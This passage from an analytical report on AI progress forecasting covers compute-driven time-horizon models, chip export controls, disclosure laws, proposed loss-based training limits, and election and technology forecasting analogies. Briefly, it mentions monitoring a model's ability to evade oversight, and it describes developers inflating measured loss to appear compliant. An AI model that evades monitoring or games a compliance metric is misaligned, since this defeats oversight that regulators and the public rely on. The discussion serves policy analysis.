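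In the long run, with growth measured in doublings per year, the model reduces to

horizon growth = γ × (1 + r) × compute growth

γ is the number of times the horizon doubles when effective compute doubles once, and r is the number of doublings in algorithmic efficiency that come from doubling the compute for experiments. The paper's estimates are about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for r. Doubling compute then produces about 0.45 doublings of the horizon through larger training runs and 0.43 through better algorithms, or 0.88 in total.

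If compute doubles every 6.2 months, the horizon doubles every seven months, so four doublings, from one hour to 16, take 28 months. If the growth rate halves, compute doubles every 12.4 months, growing just under 2 times a year instead of about 3.8, and the same four doublings take 56 months. In this model, slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress, so the delay is larger than it would be if algorithms improved at a fixed pace. With a fixed pace, only compute's direct contribution, the 0.45, would shrink, and the four doublings would take about 38 months.

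The main weakness is that compute and the horizon both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025. The model predicts this, but it would also happen if the horizon depended mostly on something else that grew over the same years. The data include no period of slow compute growth that could help distinguish these explanations.

Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for variation in compute at a single point in time by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same algorithms. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95 percent after they corrected for how well the developers had divided compute between model size and training text. With γ at 0.45, ten times the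 compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

This supports the first part of the model over four orders of magnitude of compute, although the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models. It does not test the second part, in which compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability the delay is seven years. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the doublings fall in the slow period. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening suggests, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

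The starting trend was already too slow, since the horizon has doubled about every four months since 2024. In the model, that faster pace requires compute to grow about tenfold a year instead of about 3.8-fold, but OpenAI's compute kept growing about fourfold. Developers must have found a way to get faster horizon growth from the same growth in compute, probably through reinforcement learning. The ratio between the two growth rates has therefore changed once, and a forecast of the next slowdown assumes that it will not change again.

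### AI as a researcher

The model assumes that only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress. This excludes what the paper calls a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues there is a good chance that a shortage of compute would not prevent this.

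In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their model. They weight labor at 0.67 and compute at 0.33 in algorithmic research, and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6 times a year. Halving compute growth then reduces the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, and four doublings take about 51 months. The correction is small because staff grows slowly, but AI workers could multiply much faster. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026.

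The evidence that AI already speeds up research is mixed. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast and tentatively attributed most of the speedup to AI, which counts directly against the assumption that only compute matters. Controlled tests have shown smaller effects. In July, METR had agents compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but with budgets above about $3,000, people achieved more per dollar. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, which fits the view that compute is the bottleneck, although METR thinks its setup wasted some of that compute. The test also predates GPT-6 Astra.

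A rough calculation with the paper's figures shows how much AI agents could change the forecast if they did all the research. It assumes that the number of agents a company can run grows in proportion to its compute and its algorithmic efficiency. Doubling the research workforce eventually adds 0.95 × 0.67, or 0.64, doublings of efficiency. The company can then run more agents, who add another 0.64 × 0.64, or 0.41, doublings, and so on. The series 1 + 0.64 + 0.41 + … adds up to about 2.75, so algorithms improve about 2.75 times as fast as they would without the feedback.

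If AI did all the research and compute kept doubling every 6.2 months, the horizon would double about every 3.8 months instead of every seven. That happens to match the recent pace, but the acceleration began in 2024, before agents did much research. If compute growth halved, the horizon's doubling time would rise to about 7.6 months. The paper's main result would therefore still hold with fully automated research, because the agents and their experiments both need compute.

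The result fails if the true value is 1 or more instead of 0.64, because the series then has no finite sum and algorithms keep accelerating even if compute stops growing. The margin is not large, since raising the paper's 0.95 to 1.5 would push the value past 1, and the estimate comes from a single company. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that extra researchers can always make up for missing experiments. If they cannot, the feedback is weaker.

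The 2026 evidence therefore undermines the assumption that compute is the only input, but it does not show that AI research can sustain itself without more compute. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the leading indicator most relevant to sudden changes in progress is how much AI speeds up AI research, and they want companies to measure it in a standard way. Benchmark trends show such a change only after companies have built it into new models. To conclude that AI research can sustain itself, a forecaster would also need to see research continue to speed up while compute growth slowed, but so far the leading companies' compute has kept growing quickly.

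## Trends under regulation

Forecasts of AI progress assume that companies will keep spending and that the law will let them build. Few AI laws are more than a year or two old, so some of the evidence on how regulation changes a trend has to come from older technologies. Nuclear power is a well-known example, though researchers still argue about what it shows.

### The cost of nuclear plants

Analysts often forecast a technology's cost from its *learning rate*, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total amount built doubles. If a power plant costs $2,000 per kilowatt and the learning rate is 20 percent, the forecast is $1,600 after one doubling and about $1,020 after three. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, estimated learning rates for nuclear power in seven countries. He found that costs went from falling rapidly to rising rapidly in the late 1960s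 and the 1970s, so learning rates went from positive to negative. If each doubling instead raised the cost of the plant in the example by 20 percent, the cost would be about $3,460 per kilowatt after three doublings, more than three times the forecast.

THB's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that the *overnight cost* of American nuclear plants, which excludes interest during construction, rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for later plants. Typical construction times more than tripled, from 40–60 months for American plants finished in the 1960s to 150–200 months for similar reactors by the late 1970s.

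*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives construction costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58 percent of all reactors ever built. Costs rose much more slowly in many other countries than in the United States, and in some countries and periods they fell. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

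Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object to the use of overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. If a utility spreads its spending evenly and borrows at 5 percent above inflation, interest adds about 13 percent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 47 percent to one that takes fifteen. Leaving interest out therefore makes the increase in American costs look smaller than it was.

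Koomey and colleagues also accuse Lovering and colleagues of cherry-picking data, ignoring problems with the French figures and including misleading data on experimental and demonstration reactors. Early demonstration plants tend to be small and expensive for their output, so including them can exaggerate the fall in costs before the break. France built the largest fleet outside the United States, so doubtful French figures would weaken the comparison between countries. Neither problem gives much reason to doubt the increase in American costs.

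Because other countries built similar reactors without such a steep rise, conditions in the United States must explain much of it, and regulation is an obvious candidate. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, by one of the paper's three authors, dates the escalation to after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when delays increased dramatically and costs soared for plants still under construction, about a third of the American fleet. But Lang dates the reversal to before the accident, so the accident and the rules that followed cannot have started it, although they may have made it much worse.

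Interest rates also rose in the 1970s, and demand for electricity grew more slowly, which gave utilities reasons to delay. The Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet* attributes low costs in China and South Korea to another factor, long production runs of mature designs. The comparison across countries therefore shows that the cost trend depended on national conditions, but not how much of the break in the American trend came from regulation.

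### Export controls on AI chips

American limits on chip exports to China offer a similar comparison for AI, because they restrict Chinese developers but not American ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarizes the history of these limits. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has gradually expanded its controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the export of some AI models' weights. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

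Despite the controls on shipping chips, a Chinese company could train its models on Nvidia chips without importing any by renting computing power from a data center in another country. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this route. BIS (2026) says it regulates remote access more like physical shipments. Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere. Data centers that already provide such computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule also adds license requirements for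 shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many buyers headquartered in the United States. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. In 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed, they would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, or half a percent of Grok 4's training compute. A company could get more by renting from several separate data centers, but the rule counts linked data centers together.

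### How far behind Chinese models are

The earlier controls did not obviously widen the gap between Chinese and American models. The best open-weight models are Chinese. In Ivanov's data, the best open models gained 13.3 ECI points a year between January 2025 and July 2026, compared with 14.2 points a year on Epoch's trend line for the best reasoning models from any country. At those rates, the Chinese lag would grow by less than a month each year. But without the controls, Chinese companies might have caught up, and the ECI trends cannot rule that out.

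The gap could stay steady partly because of *distillation*, in which developers train a model on answers from a more capable one. A company that relies on distillation benefits from its rivals' progress, so its trend partly follows theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that this has slowed Chinese developers. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One unnamed source said that the safeguards had contributed to holding it up and that the new chip rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

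Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely, according to the same report. Whether this would halve its rate of progress depends on how much each release improves. Suppose a Chinese model is four months behind the American frontier when it comes out. With a new model every six months, the lag grows to ten months before the next release and averages seven. If releases come once a year but each brings twice as much improvement, the average lag rises by three months, to ten, and the rate of progress stays the same. If each release brings only as much improvement as before, the rate of progress halves and the lag grows by six months every year.

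Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of the return on compute suggests that even a severe loss of compute might do limited damage at first. Cutting a training run's compute by 90 percent would shorten the resulting model's time horizon by a factor of about 2.8, a delay of about six months if horizons double every four months. Fewer experiments would also slow the search for better algorithms, so the lag would grow over time. But companies short of chips have a strong reason to use them more efficiently. Z.AI says a new design allows its GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, to match models at least about three times as large.

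*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, it will be hard to separate the effects of the chip rule and the safeguards against distillation, because both tightened at about the same time. The American nuclear industry presents the same problem, because several possible causes acted in the same decade.

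### Disclosure laws

The main American laws on frontier AI do not limit what companies can build. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

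A company can comply with both laws and still train the same models on the same schedule. Disclosure could slow a company that fears a lawsuit or bad publicity, but a forecaster has little reason to expect a break in the capability trend when such a law takes effect. A binding cap on development, by contrast, would change the trend directly.

Even a disclosure law needs a rule for which models it covers, and that rule can rely on an old trend. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI largely assumed developers would improve models by scaling up pretraining, just as companies were turning to reasoning. Faisal reports that in December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had used less than 10^26 operations to train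 most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. If that figure covers all stages of training, those models fall outside SB 53's definition. Caputo also thought pretraining might be reaching its limits, which OpenAI's loss in 2026 contradicts, but his concern about thresholds has held up.

### Pachocki's proposal

A limit on compute gradually loosens as developers find more efficient methods, because the same amount of compute then produces a better model. A limit on loss would avoid this weakness, since it would cover gains in pretraining efficiency as well as gains from more chips.

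Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not go below the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

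If developers set the limit at 0.70, when it started to matter would depend on which loss trend continued. METR's fitted line for OpenAI was at about 0.78 in November 2026. If it kept falling at the 2026 pace of 0.156 a year, it would reach 0.70 in about six months. If OpenAI was mainly catching up and its loss went back to falling by 0.04 to 0.05 a year, reaching 0.70 would take 19 to 24 months.

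Companies would also have to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, so only the second would appear to have crossed a limit between those values. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and OpenAI employees replied that this would not be hard.

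### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomes shared measurements but thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. According to Faisal, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

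Kaplan also argues that a company could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. For example, before measuring a model's loss, a developer could reduce all its probabilities by 10 percent and spread the remainder evenly over every token in the vocabulary. This adds about 0.105 to the loss, since −ln(0.9) is about 0.105, but leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. A model with a true loss of 0.65 would then have a measured loss of about 0.75 and appear to comply with a minimum of 0.70. After the test, the developer could undo the change and have the original model back.

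His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections apply most strongly to a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki called for other measurements too, and he had already listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his proposal. Kaplan wants developers to track the model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants independent auditors working inside the companies to check the results. He says these measures could work alongside a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days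 after training a frontier model before using it for AI research.

### What would happen while a limit held

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, analyzed a simple version of the proposal in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). In this version, companies stop training models with lower loss for at least a few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover support it but prefer other ways to slow development. They agree that companies could manipulate loss. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss on any text containing it, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors could catch such tricks by inspecting the training code and data, or by training the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. Cases would be harder if a company had an honest reason to change its training objective or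 tokenizer.

They worry more about an *overhang*, progress that companies have made but not yet used. If a limit stops large training runs but not research, companies will keep finding better methods. When the limit ends or a company breaks it, capabilities could rise quickly toward the level the old trend predicted. Rivals could also steal the unused methods. If OpenAI did apply two years of delayed pretraining research in early 2026, the break in its loss is an example of such a catch-up.

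A forecaster who fitted a line only to the period under the limit would underestimate progress afterward. Larsen and colleagues argue that a temporary delay can still be worthwhile because it gives people more time to prepare. They would prefer to also limit research on pretraining methods, which would reduce the overhang.

### When loss stops tracking capability

While a limit held, the best reported loss would stay near 0.70 even if capability rose. As a rough guide, Ivanov's results show ECI scores for open-weight reasoning models rising by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss. If that continued for two years under the limit, capability would rise by about 14 points, roughly a year's progress at the recent pace, but a forecaster who relied on loss alone would predict no progress.

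The true figure could be higher or lower than 6.9 points, because Ivanov's estimate comes from companies that were free to divide their effort between pretraining and reinforcement learning. As in the Lucas critique, the limit would change the decisions that produced the estimate. Companies would have more money and researchers for reinforcement learning, which could make capability rise faster at a fixed loss. Capability would rise more slowly if reinforcement learning depended on better base models to keep improving.

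The rise from GPT-4o to o3 shows that AI can progress rapidly without lower loss, and Mowshowitz attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to training after pretraining. OpenAI was developing its first reasoning models during that period, so those gains may have been unusually easy to find. Larsen and colleagues still think companies could plausibly build a superhuman AI researcher just by further training existing base models. That researcher could probably develop even more capable systems without breaking the limit on loss.

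## How far the election evidence applies to AI trends

Someone who wants to use the record of election models against forecasts of AI progress might argue as follows:

1. Election models become less accurate when forecasters carry them into a new regime.
2. Forecasters fit AI trends in much the same way as they fit election models.
3. AI is entering a new regime.
4. People should therefore trust extrapolated AI trends less than the good fit of those trends suggests.

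This is an argument by analogy, so its strength depends on whether AI forecasts share the features that made election models fail.

### Testing the premises

The election record supports only a weaker version of the claim that models lose accuracy in new regimes. Effects usually kept their sign, but their slopes varied, and some of the largest errors came from levels. Forecast accuracy in six democracies did not measurably decline over six decades. The evidence that forecasters were overconfident is stronger, and includes Silver's audit of American forecasts.

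The claim that election and AI forecasters use similar methods is true when AI forecasters fit lines to small samples of benchmark scores by least squares. It is less true of scaling laws, which developers fit to planned experiments. Extending a trend to a later date always goes beyond the range of its data, while applying an election equation seldom does, and this difference strengthens the critic's case.

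Whether AI is entering a new regime depends on the trend being forecast. A break matters for a forecast if it comes between the data and the date being predicted. Reasoning models changed the ECI trend in 2024, but a line fitted only to later models already reflects that change. The objection that the forecast crosses into a new regime applies to that line only if there is another break. One may well come, since the leading companies cannot increase their share of the world's compute forever and AI may take over more of the research.

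Past breaks in a trend are little help in predicting when the next one will come. METR's time horizons show one clear break in nearly eight years. If breaks arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another within three years is about a third. But because that rate is estimated from a single event, the 95 percent interval for this chance runs from about 1 to 88 percent.

| Case | What changed | Sign, slope and level | Direction of error | Warning |
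|---|---|---|---|---|
| American presidential models since 1992 | More polarized voters, closer elections | Signs held; slopes may have shrunk; no lasting shift in level | Mostly too high for the president's party through 2008, then no clear direction | Abramowitz doubted his own equation in 2004, 2016 and 2020 |
| British model in 2019 | Brexit, an unpopular opposition leader | Signs held; slopes uncertain; level 12 points off in one election | Too low for the government | The opposition leader's ratings, which the equation left out |
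| Election models in other countries | Institutions and party systems | Effect of growth usually positive, effect of incumbency could flip; slopes and levels differed | No consistent direction | The forecaster knows the country is different |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 | Probably delayed research and unused compute | Sign held; slope about seven times as steep; no clear jump in level | Too little progress | Almost none outside the company |
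| ECI after September 2024 | Reasoning models | Sign held; slope more than doubled; level jumped | Too little progress | Little |
| Training compute after 2018 | Budgets could not keep growing tenfold a year | Sign held; slope fell by about 40 percent on a logarithmic scale; starting level too high | Too much growth | Carey's cost calculations in 2018 |
| American nuclear costs from about 1970 | Regulation, interest rates and delays, in disputed proportions | Sign reversed | Too much progress | Repeated errors in the same direction |
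| Chinese AI models after the 2022 chip controls | Access to advanced chips | No clear break so far | None visible | The government published the rules |

Cases like these attract attention because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often trends break. The errors went in both directions, for elections and for technology. Most of the error in elections came from changes in level, while the AI trends mostly changed slope, so uncorrected errors in AI forecasts keep growing.

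### Where the resemblance holds

Election and AI forecasters both have few independent observations. METR's original exponential accounted for 98 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, a seemingly better fit than Abramowitz's 90 percent. Yet Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the same data and concluded that it is "impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone." Adding benchmarks helps less than it seems to, because different benchmarks score many of the same models. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters of advanced AI lack past forecasts with known outcomes against which to check their stated probabilities.

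With so little data, many specifications look reasonable. Several analyses of the 2024 acceleration agree that it happened but not on its date or size:

- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the break in April 2024 and found growth 1.95 times as fast afterward, just short of the doubling it used as its threshold for detecting an acceleration.
- Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also chose April 2024 for the ECI, with growth 1.9 times as fast, but October 2024 for the time horizon, with growth only 1.4 times as fast.
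- When Epoch AI separated reasoning models from the rest, the reasoning line started in September 2024 and was about 2.3 times as steep.

Multiplying a rate of 6 ECI points a year by 1.9 gives a gain of 34 points over three years, and multiplying it by 2.3 gives 41.

Forecasters of other technologies have the same difficulty. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), which examines the cost of equipment for making hydrogen from water, found that reasonable models can give very different forecasts even with the same learning rate. Suppose cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of production, and that world production doubles three times while one country's doubles once. That country's cost falls by 49 percent if its manufacturers learn from everyone's experience, but by only 20 percent if they learn just from their own. An AI forecaster must similarly choose between fitting one trend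 to the best model from any company and fitting a separate trend for each company.

Both fields also rely on proxies, such as a president's approval rating for votes and a benchmark score for useful work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) combines three proxies for progress toward automated coding: how much AI speeds up programmers, AI revenue, and the time horizon. It gives the most weight to the speedup because it is clearer what speedup would correspond to full automation, although the time horizon is easier to measure. AI proxies are also subject to Goodhart's law. Once developers train models to do well on a benchmark, the score can rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

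Forecasters in both fields adjust their models after a forecast fails. Epoch fits a separate trend line for reasoning models, and the British election model includes a dummy variable for 2019. Both changes improve the fit to past data, but they may not improve the next forecast.

### Where elections are a poor guide

A vote share must fall between 0 and 100 percent, and in practice it stays well inside that range. A party that loses badly has reason to change its leader or its policies, and governing parties tend to lose votes. American elections therefore keep returning to a fairly even split, so a guess of 50 percent is never very far off. AI has no similar level to return to, because developers keep what they have learned and build on it. According to the website Globaia, METR's time horizon was 2 seconds in 2019. A forecaster who guessed then that it would not change would now be wrong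 by a factor of about 70,000. A bad extrapolation can be just as far off, as the compute forecasts of 2018 showed.

AI researchers can also run experiments. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss by first training much smaller models, whereas nobody can rerun the 1992 election with faster growth. Experiments help less with forecasts several years ahead, because they test the training methods developers use now.

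Feedback could make AI progress harder to forecast than elections. A better AI model may help researchers build its successor sooner, and election forecasting equations have no comparable term. Forecasts can also affect AI progress, since companies invest partly based on predicted capabilities.

Finally, an election outcome is defined the same way each time, while AI benchmarks stop being useful as models approach the maximum score. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, OpenAI's o1 scored about 8 percent early on, and Gemini 3 Pro had reached 37 percent by early 2026. Tracking AI progress over a long period therefore requires combining several benchmarks, and some apparent changes in the trend may come from switching between them.

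### The record of technology forecasts

Past forecasts of technology are a closer comparison, because improvements in technology also accumulate. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They define *Moore's law* as cost falling by a constant percentage each year. Under *Wright's law*, cost falls by a constant percentage, set by the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles.

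In step-ahead tests, Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two clearly overfitted the past data, and it forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

Production of most technologies grew roughly exponentially, which makes the two laws almost equivalent. If production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts cost by 20 percent, cost falls by about 7 percent a year under either law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, got similar results from both laws for 51 products and showed that steady growth in production makes its effect on cost hard to estimate. The effect of compute on AI's time horizon is hard to estimate for the same reason, because the two rose together for years. Lafond and colleagues also tested Wright's law using the actual production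 figures for later years, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Forecasting AI from compute likewise requires a forecast of compute.

Nagy and colleagues measured error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost, and found that its square root grew by about 0.025 for each additional year. Using data up to 2009, they predicted that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of a factor of about five. Errors varied far more between technologies than between formulas, so knowing how erratic a technology is helps a forecaster more than choosing the best formula.

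Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast errors should grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*, which moves by an average amount each year plus a random surprise. The surprises last, so the forecaster starts again from the latest cost instead of expecting a return to the old line. In the simplest version,

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

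where K is the typical size of one year's surprise, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past annual changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from new surprises and the second from error in the estimated slope. With five past changes, the expected error is 1.1 × K one year ahead, 5.5 × K ten years ahead and 10 × K twenty years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only six years of data. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, because good and bad years each tended to come in runs. After they allowed for this pattern, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well at nearly every forecast length.

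The election data include several clear structural breaks, which were not removed or modeled, so the measured errors already include the errors those breaks caused. Using up to 16 years of past data instead of four also improved the forecasts, by about as much as expected if trends stay constant. If large breaks had been common, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. This is the best evidence against the view that breaks make extrapolation useless.

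AI forecasts may still have large errors. The reasoning-era ECI trend is only about two years old. With m = 2, the formula gives an expected error of 1.2 × K one year ahead and 2.7 × K three years ahead, even if the trend never breaks again. K may also be large for AI, because technologies that improved faster also varied more from year to year. Among the 53 technologies, each extra percentage point of annual improvement went with about 0.76 points more variation.

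### Did the researchers pick steady technologies?

The data Nagy and colleagues used favor successful technologies to some extent. They included every technology they could find, but required at least ten unbroken years of data on cost and production, which excluded products that failed within a few years. In Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*, the economist William Nordhaus said that "history is written only about the victors," and that laws like Moore's therefore cannot predict the path of very young technologies. The data also contain few cases of falling production, so they offer little evidence about what happens when demand or investment dries up.

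Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They judged this from each technology's full history, which a forecaster in the middle of that history would not have had. The test also favors steady trends, because it compares the average improvement with its variation. A technology that improves by an average of 3 percent a year over 20 years passes if its yearly changes have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, but fails if the standard deviation is 15. Farmer and Lafond's results changed little when they removed half the technologies at random, but that check cannot reveal a bias that affects the whole collection.

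The errors they report are therefore probably smaller than those to expect for a new technology whose future is uncertain. AI has already survived in the market, so Nordhaus's objection applies to it less than to an untried invention, although nuclear power had also survived in the market when its costs began to rise.

Most of these data are costs, and capabilities may improve less smoothly. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used about 1.74 million product records to track the best electronic components on sale. For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, M'Hamdi and Jeong looked for years in which the best available value improved by more than about 26 percent. Of the episodes of rapid improvement, 77.8 percent lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with a year of rapid improvement, the first year supplied 79.3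 percent of the gain on average. That share is high partly because the windows were chosen to start with a large improvement. Even so, the results suggest that jumps like the one in 2024 are normal for technology. In an extension to 204 capabilities, data on competing products and manufacturers did not help forecast the next advance.

### Wider intervals without a direction

Technology forecasts have erred in both directions. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast. They also cite evidence that for several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

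Clean energy forecasts made the opposite error. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* compared forecasts for six energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. Statistical models did better than experts, but every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, probably because policies and markets had changed across the energy sector. Some of the researchers warned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that six technologies are too few to show that models generally beat experts.

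Predictions of a plateau have a poor record here as well. *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (Baumgärtner, 2025) examined recent forecasts of limits to solar and wind power and found that many failed proper statistical testing. Neither technology had clearly departed from exponential growth. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) found biases in the standard way of estimating S-curves.

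The election evidence does not show which way AI forecasts will err. Election forecasts that were too high for a president's party have no equivalent in AI, and even election forecasts did not keep erring in that direction. AI forecasts have more often been too cautious. Sarma and colleagues report that the dates for human-level AI have moved earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute. But this evidence comes from AI rather than elections, and the compute forecasts of 2018 erred the other way. Predicting a slowdown requires a specific reason, such as a limit on spending, and so does predicting an acceleration.

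The analogy supports a wider interval around the same central forecast. Epoch's line gives an ECI of 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 166 to 176. A forecaster who thinks the true uncertainty is twice as large should use 162 to 182. Lowering the central forecast to 162 would be a separate claim that progress is about to slow.

When a quantity grows exponentially, more uncertainty about its growth rate can raise the average forecast. If the time horizon is certain to double every four months, it grows 8-fold in a year. If it is equally likely to double every three months or every six, it grows either 16-fold or 4-fold, which averages to 10-fold.

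## Ways to forecast across a possible break

Besides widening the interval, a forecaster who suspects a break can use other methods, most of which either add newer information or rely less on old data. Each of these methods can make a forecast worse, especially if no break has happened.

### Adding current polls to fundamentals

A *synthetic model* combines a fundamentals model with current polls. Lewis-Beck and Dassonneville (2015), in *Forecasting Elections in Europe*, built such models for Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom. In the usual design, one regression predicts the government's vote from economic growth and the government's popularity. A second regression combines that prediction with the polls:

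vote = a + b × prediction from fundamentals + c × median poll

Polls can reflect things the fundamentals leave out, such as a new party leader. *Comparative Election Forecasting* (Lewis-Beck and Dassonneville, 2015) applies the method from six months before the vote. Fisher and Lewis-Beck report that as the election approaches, polls predict better and economic growth predicts worse. In *The British general election*, Lewis-Beck found that forecasting four months ahead worked best in Britain.

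Graefe (2018), in *Predicting elections*, tested a simpler combination on the four American elections from 2004 to 2016. He averaged the polls, a political expert's forecast and the mean of five fundamentals models, giving each equal weight. The polls missed by 1.5 points on average, the experts by 1.6 and the fundamentals by 3.2. The combination missed by 1.2 points, 19 percent less than the polls and 24 percent less than the experts.

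The fundamentals helped despite their large errors because they sometimes erred in the opposite direction. If one forecast is 1 point too high and another is 2.5 points too low, their average is only 0.75 points too low. If both are too high by those amounts, the average is 1.75 points too high, which is worse than the better forecast. In 2004 and 2016 the fundamentals and the polls erred in opposite directions, and the combination beat both the polls and the experts. In 2008 and 2012 all three erred in the same direction, and the combination did not beat both.

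Adding polls also fails when the polls are wrong. Before the 2015 British election, polls understated Conservative support by about 4 points, and the three best forecasts of Conservative seats used no data on voting intentions.

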